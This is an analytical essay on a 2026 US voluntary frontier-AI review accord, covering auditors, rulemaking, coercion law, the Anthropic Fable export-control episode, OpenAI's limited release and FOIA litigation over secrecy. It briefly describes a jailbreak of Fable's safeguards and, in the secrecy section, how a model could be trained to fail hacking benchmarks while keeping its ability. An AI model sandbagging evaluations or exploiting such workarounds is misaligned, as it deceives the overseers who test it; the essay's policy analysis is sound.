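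The outside auditor is the most promising part of the accord, but the accord provides less than the term suggests. American law requires companies listed on a stock exchange to have their accounts audited. A public board inspects the auditors, who work to common standards, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the accord's four layers give neither the government nor the public a right to see the report. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

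The timetable adds to this worry because the six companies will choose their auditors before the control standards are due. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Without a common standard, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls but has no agreed basis for judging whether those controls are good enough.

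Nobody has a stated power to punish a breach. Éric Barbry, a French lawyer, made this point to AFP but added that companies "cannot simply" brush aside a voluntary code when calls for regulation are growing. Publication makes the accord harder to brush aside. A journalist or investor can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor, as it promised, but outsiders cannot ask an equally precise question about the framework.

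### What negotiation gains and what it gives up

Speed is the most obvious argument for negotiating criteria. Officials completed the framework within the 60 days that EO 14409 allowed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average. Protect Democracy alleges that leading developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, so a rule that took four years would address models no longer in use.

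But agencies can move much faster than this. If they have good cause, they can issue a rule at once and explain in it why they could not wait, and many take comments afterwards. The same office found in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without publishing a proposal first. Agencies still need a statute that authorizes the rule, so the main practical advantage of negotiation is that it lets officials act when Congress has not.

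The companies' knowledge is a better reason than speed to involve them. They know how to get the best performance out of their models, and they have reason to share more with officials who cannot use the information to penalise them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions open.

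The best evidence on bargaining over rules comes from negotiated rulemaking, mostly at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), Cary Coglianese found that the EPA's negotiated rules had taken a little under three years on average, about as long as its other significant rules. He also found that opponents had challenged six of the twelve completed rules in court, a higher rate than for the agency's significant rules in general. Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped devise the procedure, disputed both findings in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000). He argued that Coglianese had counted delays unrelated to the negotiations and had treated minor lawsuits like serious ones.

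Participants liked the procedure more than these figures would suggest. Jody Freeman and Laura Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, analysed interviews with participants in eight negotiated and six conventional EPA rulemakings. Those who had negotiated rated the process and the resulting rule more highly and reported learning more.

These findings support the framework less than they seem to. Even on Harter's figures, negotiated rules took far longer than 60 days, so bargaining cannot explain the framework's speed. Officials were fast because they skipped the public steps that negotiated rulemaking keeps. The satisfied participants had also sat on committees that were supposed to represent every affected interest, including environmental groups. Their answers are not evidence of what companies and researchers who were never invited would think of a framework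 they have not read. The findings also concern pollution rules from the 1980s and 1990s, which are quite different from secret tests of AI models.

Supporters of public rules argue first that rules treat companies equally. A rule applies to every company that meets its conditions, whether or not officials invited it to a briefing, while the accord does not cover Microsoft or Amazon. However, open procedures do not give everyone equal influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments on them, and found that agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted but did not do the same for other commenters. The study was possible because the proposals, comments and final rules were all public, and no one could repeat it on the framework, which has no comparable public record.

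The requirement to give reasons would probably have made the most difference in 2026. In a comment period, somebody would certainly have objected to the reported exclusion of open models, and officials would have had to answer or risk losing in court. They may have a good answer, but they have not had to give it.

Public rules also last longer than negotiated arrangements, which officials can change as quietly as they made them, as NIST did with its 2024 testing agreements. Companies have little protection against such changes. In *USA Group Loan Services v. Riley* (1996), student-loan companies complained that the Education Department had broken a promise to follow the consensus of a negotiated rulemaking committee. The appeals court held that such a promise would have been unenforceable. A developer that relied on an official's assurance about the framework could likewise be unable to enforce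 it.

Congress could give the arrangement a firmer basis by passing a statute to support it, as the European Union has done for its code of practice for AI developers. The accord allows for this in its last paragraph, which states that "it may make sense to codify these steps". ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued in September that legislators needed full access to the framework while they worked on such a law.

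At least one large developer, Microsoft, also wants a statute. *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft wants governments to build on the industry's existing standards and use its expertise from the start, but to keep authority over the requirements. This is close to the process the Negotiated Rulemaking Act already allows, in which companies help write the proposal and everyone else can read and contest it before it binds anyone.

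## When a voluntary arrangement is binding in practice

The 2026 framework can do without a statute only if developers are free to stay out of it. The government maintains that they are, but within four weeks of EO 14409 it had forced one leading developer to withdraw two models, and another had held back a model at the government's request.

### How to tell a request from an order

Whether a company acts voluntarily depends on whether it can refuse, what it would lose by refusing, and whether the party making the request would impose that loss. The source of the loss matters because companies can often lose money by refusing without being coerced. If the fictitious developer Northfield skips the government's review and its customers then prefer a rival's reviewed model, Northfield loses money, but nobody has forced it to do anything. If officials respond by canceling its contracts, they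 are penalizing it for refusing.

Officials persuade a company by giving it reasons, as when they show Northfield that Osprey can break into hospital networks and Northfield delays the release because of what it has learned. In bargaining, each side offers something the other wants but has no right to, such as early access to a model in exchange for help from NSA experts. Officials coerce a company by threatening to make it worse off if it refuses.

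The philosopher Robert Nozick's "Coercion" (1969) distinguishes threats from offers by comparing the proposed consequence with the normal or expected course of events. On this view, promising a new contract is an offer, while warning that an existing contract will end is usually a threat. The distinction is hard to apply to frontier AI because there is hardly any normal course of events to compare against. When officials tell Northfield that it may release Osprey once it fixes a flaw, they are making a threat if Northfield was already entitled to release the model, and an offer if it was not.

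### What American courts count as coercion

American courts have dealt with informal pressure mostly in cases about free speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unfit for young people. The commission had no power to ban a book, but it reminded distributors of its duty to recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited them to ask what they had done about the lists. The state argued that distributors were free to ignore the notices. The Supreme Court rejected this argument and held the scheme unconstitutional.

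The Court unanimously applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurance market Lloyd's of London if it stopped insuring gun groups. Vullo had also published letters urging insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to such groups. The Court held that these allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion. It considered four factors that lower courts had used: the official's tone, the official's regulatory authority, whether the recipient saw the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned adverse consequences.

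Officials may still try to persuade companies and enforce the law against real violations. Plaintiffs must also show that the pressure changed what the company did. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court turned away a claim that federal officials had pressured social media platforms into removing posts, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing them. A plaintiff can also win on the principle and still receive no compensation. An appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages.

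Courts also have not settled whether these cases protect the release of a model. Some courts have treated published computer code as speech, but a customer of a closed model sends requests to the developer's servers and never receives the code.

*Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Labor* (1999) fits the framework better because it did not involve speech. The federal workplace safety agency invited employers at dangerous sites to join a "cooperative compliance program". Employers that joined had to adopt safety programmes that went beyond the law, and in return their chance of an inspection fell by 70 to 90%, while those that declined stayed on the inspection list. A federal appeals court called the voluntary form "a veil for the threat it obscures" and struck the programme down because the agency had not taken public comments.

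The agency had the authority to inspect those workplaces, but it lost because it used inspections to enforce a separate set of demands. If officials used export controls or contracts to make developers join the framework, a court could likewise decide that the framework was a binding rule rather than a statement of policy. But the safety agency had put the link between refusal and inspection in writing, and a developer would have to prove such a link without having the framework's text to show the court.

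### The directive against Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organizations that use its models to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government and UK AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

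The trouble started with Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, whose researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a White House call about something else. He then told Treasury Secretary Bessent directly, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Axios found that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

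The next day, a Friday, officials first tried to get Fable withdrawn by phone. One official told Axios that they had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic. An Anthropic source said that the company was given 90 minutes in a 1 p.m. call to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Protect Democracy attributes the 90-minute deadline to the directive, but the Anthropic source's account places it in the earlier call.

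The directive required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. It warned of criminal and civil penalties. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

The government and Anthropic disagree about what led to the export controls. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Other sources told Fox Business that the company had dismissed the government's first warnings, even though officials had made clear that this release would be the first test case for EO 14409. A source close to Anthropic said the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. The two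 sides also dispute whether the company had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat.

They also disagree about the danger. Fox Business reported that the workaround had opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said the workaround amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion and had itself shown Moussouris the report. But its claim is specific enough for others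 to check, whereas the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

Officials and developers had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak was. A source quoted in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) said such a measure might have prevented the export controls. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score close to zero for added ability if Anthropic's tests are right, though Anthropic designed the scale after the event.

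Anthropic could still lawfully refuse during the phone calls, but not after the directive arrived, so the calls are better evidence of how voluntary the arrangement was. Anthropic did not take the models down in time, and within hours the government had cut off its two best products. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". The consequences therefore depended on how the company responded, as they do with a threat.

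If the danger was as great as officials believed, they still had good reason to issue the directive when the company did not act. But the directive may have been unlawful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground" because the powers behind it were never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. One of Anthropic's customers has sued over it.

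### How the models came back

The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the Commerce Department's official reason, a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (the risk that they would reach the wrong hands). But The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement in exchange for security commitments from Anthropic.

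Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government several things as well:

- earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- its own technical staff to work beside the government's evaluators
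- computing power for government testing and research
- threat reports before publication, and participation in the clearinghouse that became GOLD EAGLE

Anthropic wrote that the list combined existing work with new proposals, so the directive did not produce all of it. Both sides gained something, but on Nozick's test the outcome is a bargain only if the controls were justified. The government gave Anthropic permission to sell a product that it had been selling freely on 11 June. The early access Anthropic promised is close to what developers are asked to provide voluntarily under EO 14409, but Anthropic was negotiating while a compulsory order kept its best models off the market.

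### OpenAI's limited release

No export control applied to GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model to a few partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American developer to limit a model before release. A source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic, spoke to Altman that week. Lutnick wanted assurance that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

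Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented its decision as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, but *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials were approving access customer by customer. Approving each customer gives the government a veto, which it would not have if it only received a list. Even as it went along with the process, OpenAI publicly objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks (quoted by Cybersecurity Dive).

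CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July. In reply to the report of a "green light", a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Altman told CNBC that the process had been "very productive", and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had made many changes during its talks with officials.

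No one has reported a threat to OpenAI, and some evidence suggests that officials persuaded the company rather than coerced it. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, and it may have shared the concern about hacking. But the request came about two weeks after the directive and involved an official who had just demonstrated his power. Of the four factors in *Vullo*, regulatory authority was plainly present, but there was no public sign of a threatening tone or any mention of consequences. The remaining factor is how OpenAI understood the request, which only the company knows.

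One person in the industry told Axios after the directive that "companies will not screw with the White House" and called it a "de-facto licensing regime". An administration official told the same reporters that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration. That statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies alone make release decisions.

### Whether this is a secret regulatory regime

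Protect Democracy alleges in its complaint that these events add up to "a secret de facto regulatory regime". The complaint does not set out the argument step by step, but it needs at least four premises:

1. In practice, the government decides which frontier models companies may release, when and to whom.
2. Developers cannot ignore these decisions without the government making them pay for it.
3. The decisions come from a standing arrangement for a class of models and are not separate responses to emergencies.
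4. The public cannot see the arrangement's terms or its legal basis.

The premise about secrecy is the strongest, since the White House has withheld the framework from the public but shown it to selected companies. The June results were less secret than the framework, but only because Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed them.

There is also good evidence that the government controls releases, though only for three models. The White House could point to its statement on the day of the order that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). That rebuts the claim that the government reviews every model, but it does not show that review is voluntary for the few models covered. The order's disclaimer of licensing does not show this either, because the Commerce Department used a different power to stop Anthropic.

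The best evidence that developers can refuse without penalty comes from before June. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements almost two years after Anthropic and OpenAI, and no public account suggests that the government punished them for waiting. As The Next Web observed when they signed, a company that found dangerous capabilities in its model could legally decline to submit it. American testing therefore seems to have been voluntary in that period, before officials had decided that models as strong as Mythos were a matter of national security.

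No developer is publicly known to have refused a request about such a model since then and gone unpunished. This is weak evidence that none has, because neither side would have much reason to announce a quiet refusal. The nearest thing to a departure from the process came when Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 organizations to the 111 the administration had approved to receive an earlier version of Mythos. According to reporting by *The Washington Post* that Herrera and Nolan summarize, this damaged the security agencies' trust in the company, and the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. OpenAI criticized the process without visible consequences, but it had done what the government asked.

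The premise about a standing arrangement has the least support. Both episodes took place before officials had finished the framework, so they show what the government can do without it. Protect Democracy alleges that officials apply the review to each frontier release, but it does so "on information and belief", meaning that it believes the claim but cannot yet prove it. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the August meeting had agreed to the arrangement. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source said the arrangement relied on companies that wanted to be in the government's "good graces", which could reflect fear or ordinary business sense.

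A delay alone does little to show that a voluntary arrangement is binding, since developers also delay models for their own reasons. On 30 November, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Anthropic was using the extra time to develop new protections, and that its CEO, Dario Amodei, might wait longer if progress by January was too slow.

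The government has shown that it can stop the release of a model at Mythos's level, and every leading developer knows it. A request from the same officials about such a model is therefore no longer easy to refuse, even if they intend it to be voluntary. The evidence so far does not support the broader claim that a regime exists.

### Contracts, liability and guidance

Officials also have less public ways to penalize companies that refuse. The most powerful is probably to use the government's position as a customer. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed it to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Herrera and Nolan report that when the talks failed, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models and labelled it a "supply chain risk", which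 the government had never done to an American business. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

A government, like any customer, can normally stop buying from a company. The label went further by also barring defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in their Pentagon work, so the company stood to lose business with other firms. The dispute was about how the military could use the models, not pre-release testing. But a company that has fallen out with the government over a contract cannot be sure that officials will judge its next model on the evidence alone. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute raised this worry on the day Trump signed the order, telling O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic.

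In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects government contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for speech on matters of public concern. The ruling could help a developer that criticized the review, but probably not one that just declined to take part.

In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advised clients of the law firm Skadden that the order does not contemplate penalties for staying out. But they warned that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning federal contracts, getting early access to the government's cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners. A company denied trusted-partner status would at most miss out on a new benefit, but losing contracts would be much closer to a penalty for a company that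 already depends on federal business.

Legal liability could also give companies a reason to join the model review. The protections behind GOLD EAGLE do not add to that reason, because they cover qualifying exchanges about cyber threats whether or not a company joins. The law firm Ropes & Gray identified a more serious pressure, which is that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to harden into "de facto standards of care". A standard of care is the level of caution that a court expects of a reasonable company. If criminals used Osprey to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers could argue that a careful developer would have put the model through the government's review. The cost to Northfield would come from a lawsuit rather than coercion by officials, but the company would have much the same reason to take part. Secrecy weakens this pressure, because the hospital could hardly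 prove what an unpublished framework required.

Guidance to particular industries could work even less directly. EO 14409 instructs the government's cybersecurity agency to issue binding directives on the defence of civilian federal systems. These bind agencies, not private firms, but Alston & Bird, another law firm, advised companies that support the government to check whether their contracts account for the AI-enabled defences the order promotes. Banks are more exposed because regulators examine them regularly. If examiners started asking whether a bank's AI models had been through federal review, the bank would ask its suppliers the same question, and a developer that had not taken part would lose customers even if no official ever contacted it.

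The Treasury helps run the framework and also houses the regulator that supervises national banks. In April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting to warn them about Mythos. Such a warning is persuasion, but telling the same executives to buy only reviewed models would look much more like Vullo's letters to insurers and banks.

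## Secrecy: its kinds and the reasons given for it

Outsiders cannot determine whether the American review amounts to a regime while its terms stay hidden. Officials withhold different parts of it on different legal grounds, some much firmer than others. They classified the benchmark, promise to protect what developers submit, and treat drafts and legal advice as internal. Until October, they seemed to be withholding the framework only because they preferred to.

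### Four kinds of secret

Information is classified when an authorized official judges that its release would damage national security. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, sets the rules and has three levels, for leaks that could cause "damage" (confidential), "serious damage" (secret) or "exceptionally grave damage" (top secret). To see such information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a work-related reason. Leaking it can be a crime. Officials may not classify something to hide a breach of the law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. EO 14409 makes the benchmarking process and its threshold classified.

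A company's confidential information is different because it belongs to the company. For the fictitious developer Northfield, it would include the design of Osprey and its customer list. Northfield can publish these at any time, but a federal employee who discloses them without authority can go to prison under the Trade Secrets Act.

Officials' internal discussions also get some protection from disclosure, on the theory that people give franker advice when they do not expect it to become public. The protection covers drafts, recommendations and legal advice, but generally not the decision itself, so an agency can keep the memos about a new policy secret but not the policy.

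Many other government records are secret only because nobody has published them. In August, the framework appeared to be one of these, because EO 14409 did not classify it and, as Axios noted, did not require officials to publish it. A FOIA request can end this kind of secrecy, since an agency must release a requested record unless it fits one of the law's nine exemptions.

### The request and the lawsuit

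On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent the same request to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) sought three things about both the framework and GOLD EAGLE: the text or terms, the companies involved or considered, and the legal authority. Among its reasons, the group cited a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that President Trump took a close interest in how much companies gave to his political causes. It wanted the public to be able to check whether such money affected how the government treated AI companies.

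The four offices were slow to respond. ONCD replied after ten days that it would need more than 20 days, citing "limited resources". The science office wanted the request delivered another way, so Protect Democracy sent it again on 25 August. The other two did not acknowledge the request within the ten days the law allows for deciding whether to expedite it. On 1 September the group sued all four and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order a judge can make before deciding the whole case. It wanted the searches finished by 15 September and the records by 30 September, arguing that California's legislators, investors and independent evaluators would otherwise have to make decisions without knowing the federal rules. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) calls for rigorous tests of frontier models, but objects that the government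 set up its process in secret, without legal authority and without oversight from Congress.

Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported on 15 September that the government had handed over 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. The visible parts showed little more than that Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The name of the file Marcus linked to marks the pages as the science office's first batch, so they appear to have come from only one of the four defendants.

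On the same day, the two sides told the court that the group had narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The government answered for all four offices on 30 October. ONCD wrote that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and that all were exempt in full.

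These 60 pages include messages dated as late as 17 September, two days after Marcus published, so they can't just be a copy of the 132 pages. Some of the older records may be in both batches, but nobody has established which. The framework is only seven pages long, so it can't account for all 132 pages.

Protect Democracy posted the letter together with a Vaughn index. An index of this kind, named after a 1973 case, describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it, so that the requester and the judge can test the claim. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists its contents:

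| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. The agreement may only have set dates. The group's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, had told Marcus that she expected a deal on a "production schedule", and a schedule does not oblige the government to release anything it considers exempt.

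As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions, and the case still appears to be open. In most such cases, the government next files sworn statements defending each exemption and asks the judge to rule. The judge can read the records privately and order the agencies to release them.

### The four exemptions

The government needs only one valid exemption for each passage it withholds, so it can still withhold a passage if one exemption is weak but another applies.

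*Exemption 1* protects properly classified information. The government claimed it for the framework and the messages about trusted partners, saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That phrase matches none of the three classification levels in Executive Order 13526, though it is closest to the definition of top secret. Courts usually accept an agency's account of the harm if it is detailed and plausible.

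*Exemption 3* applies when another statute forbids disclosure. In a 2020 ruling summarized in *Court Decisions*, a digest of rulings, a judge let the Agriculture Department withhold the numbers that identify farms because a farm statute bars officials from disclosing them. For the AI records, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects threat data and defensive measures that companies share with the government. Some of the messages about partners might contain such material, but the Act is a poor fit for most of the framework, which officials wrote to tell companies how a review works.

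The government often wins on Exemptions 1 and 3 together in national security cases. In one case, summarized in the Department of Justice's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), both exemptions depended on whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. The 2015 Act protects something else, so the government will need a separate argument for each exemption here.

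*Exemption 4* covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. The government used it only for the messages about trusted partners, which it said drew on confidential customer lists that ONCD had received. Confidentiality is a good reason to hide the names of a developer's customers, but a weaker reason to hide which of them the government cleared, since clearance is an official decision about who gets a powerful model first.

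These messages begin on 25 June, the day before OpenAI announced its limited release of GPT-5.6, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework. They were still doing so seven weeks after they finished it. This is some of the best evidence so far for Protect Democracy's claim that a standing arrangement exists, although the index does not name the models.

*Exemption 5* protects internal papers that the government could also keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. The government relied on the privileges for deliberation, legal advice and communications with the president. The draft executive order fits the exemption easily because it is a draft and includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. But it is the only record the government cited on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, and it dates from nine days before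 Trump signed the final order. Officials did not list a finished statement of their legal authority, if they ever wrote one, or any terms for companies that take part in GOLD EAGLE.

The deliberative process privilege looks like a weak basis for withholding the framework. The framework is a finished policy, and in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot use Exemption 5 to hide its "working law". The exemption also covers only papers that stay inside the government. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Court refused to apply it to papers that Indian tribes had sent to officials, because the tribes were arguing for their own share of scarce water. AI companies have at least as large a stake in the framework. Axios reported in September that the companies had edited and returned a draft, then seen the final version at the August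 meeting, where officials did not let them scan or photograph it.

The presidential privilege is more promising for the government because it can cover final documents. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own FOIA request, argued to Mitchell that ONCD and the departments that carry out the order "do not have executive privilege". A 2013 case, *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State*, gives him some support. The judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid because the government had circulated it well beyond the president's close advisers. But other judges need not follow that ruling, and the framework may have circulated less widely within the government.

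Even a valid exemption rarely covers every line of a record. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, quoting earlier cases, said an agency must release the rest unless it is "inextricably intertwined" with the exempt parts. ONCD says it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages. That is hard to believe of the whole framework, because a voluntary procedure must at least explain how a company can take part.

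### Whether the framework is classified

The national security claim is the government's best legal argument, but it is hard to reconcile with what an official told Axios on 3 August. Asked about the framework, the official said the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. Protect Democracy based part of its case on this reply.

The official may have spoken loosely. The remark does not name the framework, and an official talking to the press might not have known every marking on it. It may also be that only some passages are classified, such as any that describe the threshold. In that case the remark was roughly right, but the government would have to release the other passages or find another exemption for them.

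Or someone may have classified the framework after August. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a record after a member of the public has requested it, but they must decide document by document, under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or another designated senior official. The ban on photographs at the August meeting makes this more plausible. People normally leave their phones outside a room where officials discuss classified papers, so the ban suggests the document was sensitive but not classified then. This is only an inference, and some of those present may have held clearances.

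The remark probably does not bind the government in court. Judges generally require an official, documented disclosure of the same information before they hold that an agency has given up its secrecy, and an unnamed official's comment to a reporter does not meet that requirement. But the judge can still ask who classified the framework, when and at what level. If it was classified after 7 August, the government will have to show that the request was not the reason.

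The harm is also hard to picture from what has leaked. One source told Axios that the framework's definition of a covered model amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". A definition that vague would be of little use to a foreign spy. The seven pages may contain more than the sources remembered or chose to share.

### Reasons for keeping criteria secret

Officials have not explained the secrecy in much detail. Mitchell reported two defences of it, national security and that the document was still changing. *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons. The second defence is poor, because agencies routinely publish drafts and dated revisions. Semafor reported in September that more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right had asked for the text. Neil Chilson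 of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, made a sensible distinction when he told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works".

Four arguments for secrecy that often come up in debates about testing are better than the ones officials have offered: developers would train for published tests, attackers would learn from them, companies have trade secrets to protect, and companies share more in private. The table gives a judgement of how far each argument justifies withholding each part of the criteria.

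| Reason | Risk tested for | Method | Test items | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers train for the test | Not at all | A little | Strongly | Somewhat |
| Criteria guide attackers | Hardly | Where it uses secret techniques | Strongly | Somewhat |
| Trade secrets | Not at all | Where it exposes a model's design | Only if a developer wrote them | Not at all |
| Companies share more in private | Hardly | Somewhat | If developers contribute them | A little |

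**Training for the test.** A developer that knows the questions can train its model on them, either deliberately or because they appear on web pages in its training data. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems to match a popular public set. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones, though the leading models of the time showed little sign of this.

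With dangerous abilities, however, a developer wants a low score. Northfield could train Osprey to fail the particular hacking tasks in the benchmark while leaving it just as able to attack a hospital. This is an excellent reason to hide the test items. It is also some reason to hide the threshold, since a company that knew a model was covered at 50% could aim for 49%. That would be welcome if the model became less dangerous, but not if only its score fell. Disclosing the method would help a developer less, though one that knew the exact format of the test could train its model to recognize it. EO 14409 already discloses that the government tests for hacking, and knowing this gives a developer nothing to memorize.

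The best reply to the concern about gaming is that publishing the framework would not make the problem much worse. Testers need to keep the answers from developers, because only developers can train frontier models, but officials showed the framework to several of the largest developers and withheld it from everyone else. Those developers can already use what they know to game it. This reply does not apply to the benchmark's items, because publishing those would reveal them to developers that may not have seen them.

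One reason given for secrecy is that publication could help attackers. The benchmark's tasks may draw on methods that the NSA uses in its own operations, or on unfixed software flaws. Publishing them would help criminals and show foreign governments what the agency knows. The items in a biological test could come close to a recipe for a weapon. A detailed threshold might also reveal what kind of attack officials think American networks could not withstand, though a bare number such as "50% of tasks" would be useless to an attacker without the tasks.

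The risk of helping attackers justifies keeping only part of the process secret. Attackers could learn from what UK AISI published about The Last Ones that Mythos was good at hacking, but Anthropic had already announced that. They can also test a model themselves once it is on sale, so its general abilities do not stay secret for long. Defenders need this information as much as attackers do. A hospital that knows models can now cross a weakly defended network by themselves has a reason to strengthen its own. A government can publish the general danger and keep the details for people with clearance, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its rule on attackers.

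One reason for secrecy is to protect trade secrets. Testers who work on an unreleased model without its safeguards may learn how the developer built it, which would be valuable to a competitor. Detailed results could also show where the model is weak, and the terms of access may describe how the developer's systems fit together. A developer that could not trust officials to keep this information confidential would be unwise to volunteer for testing.

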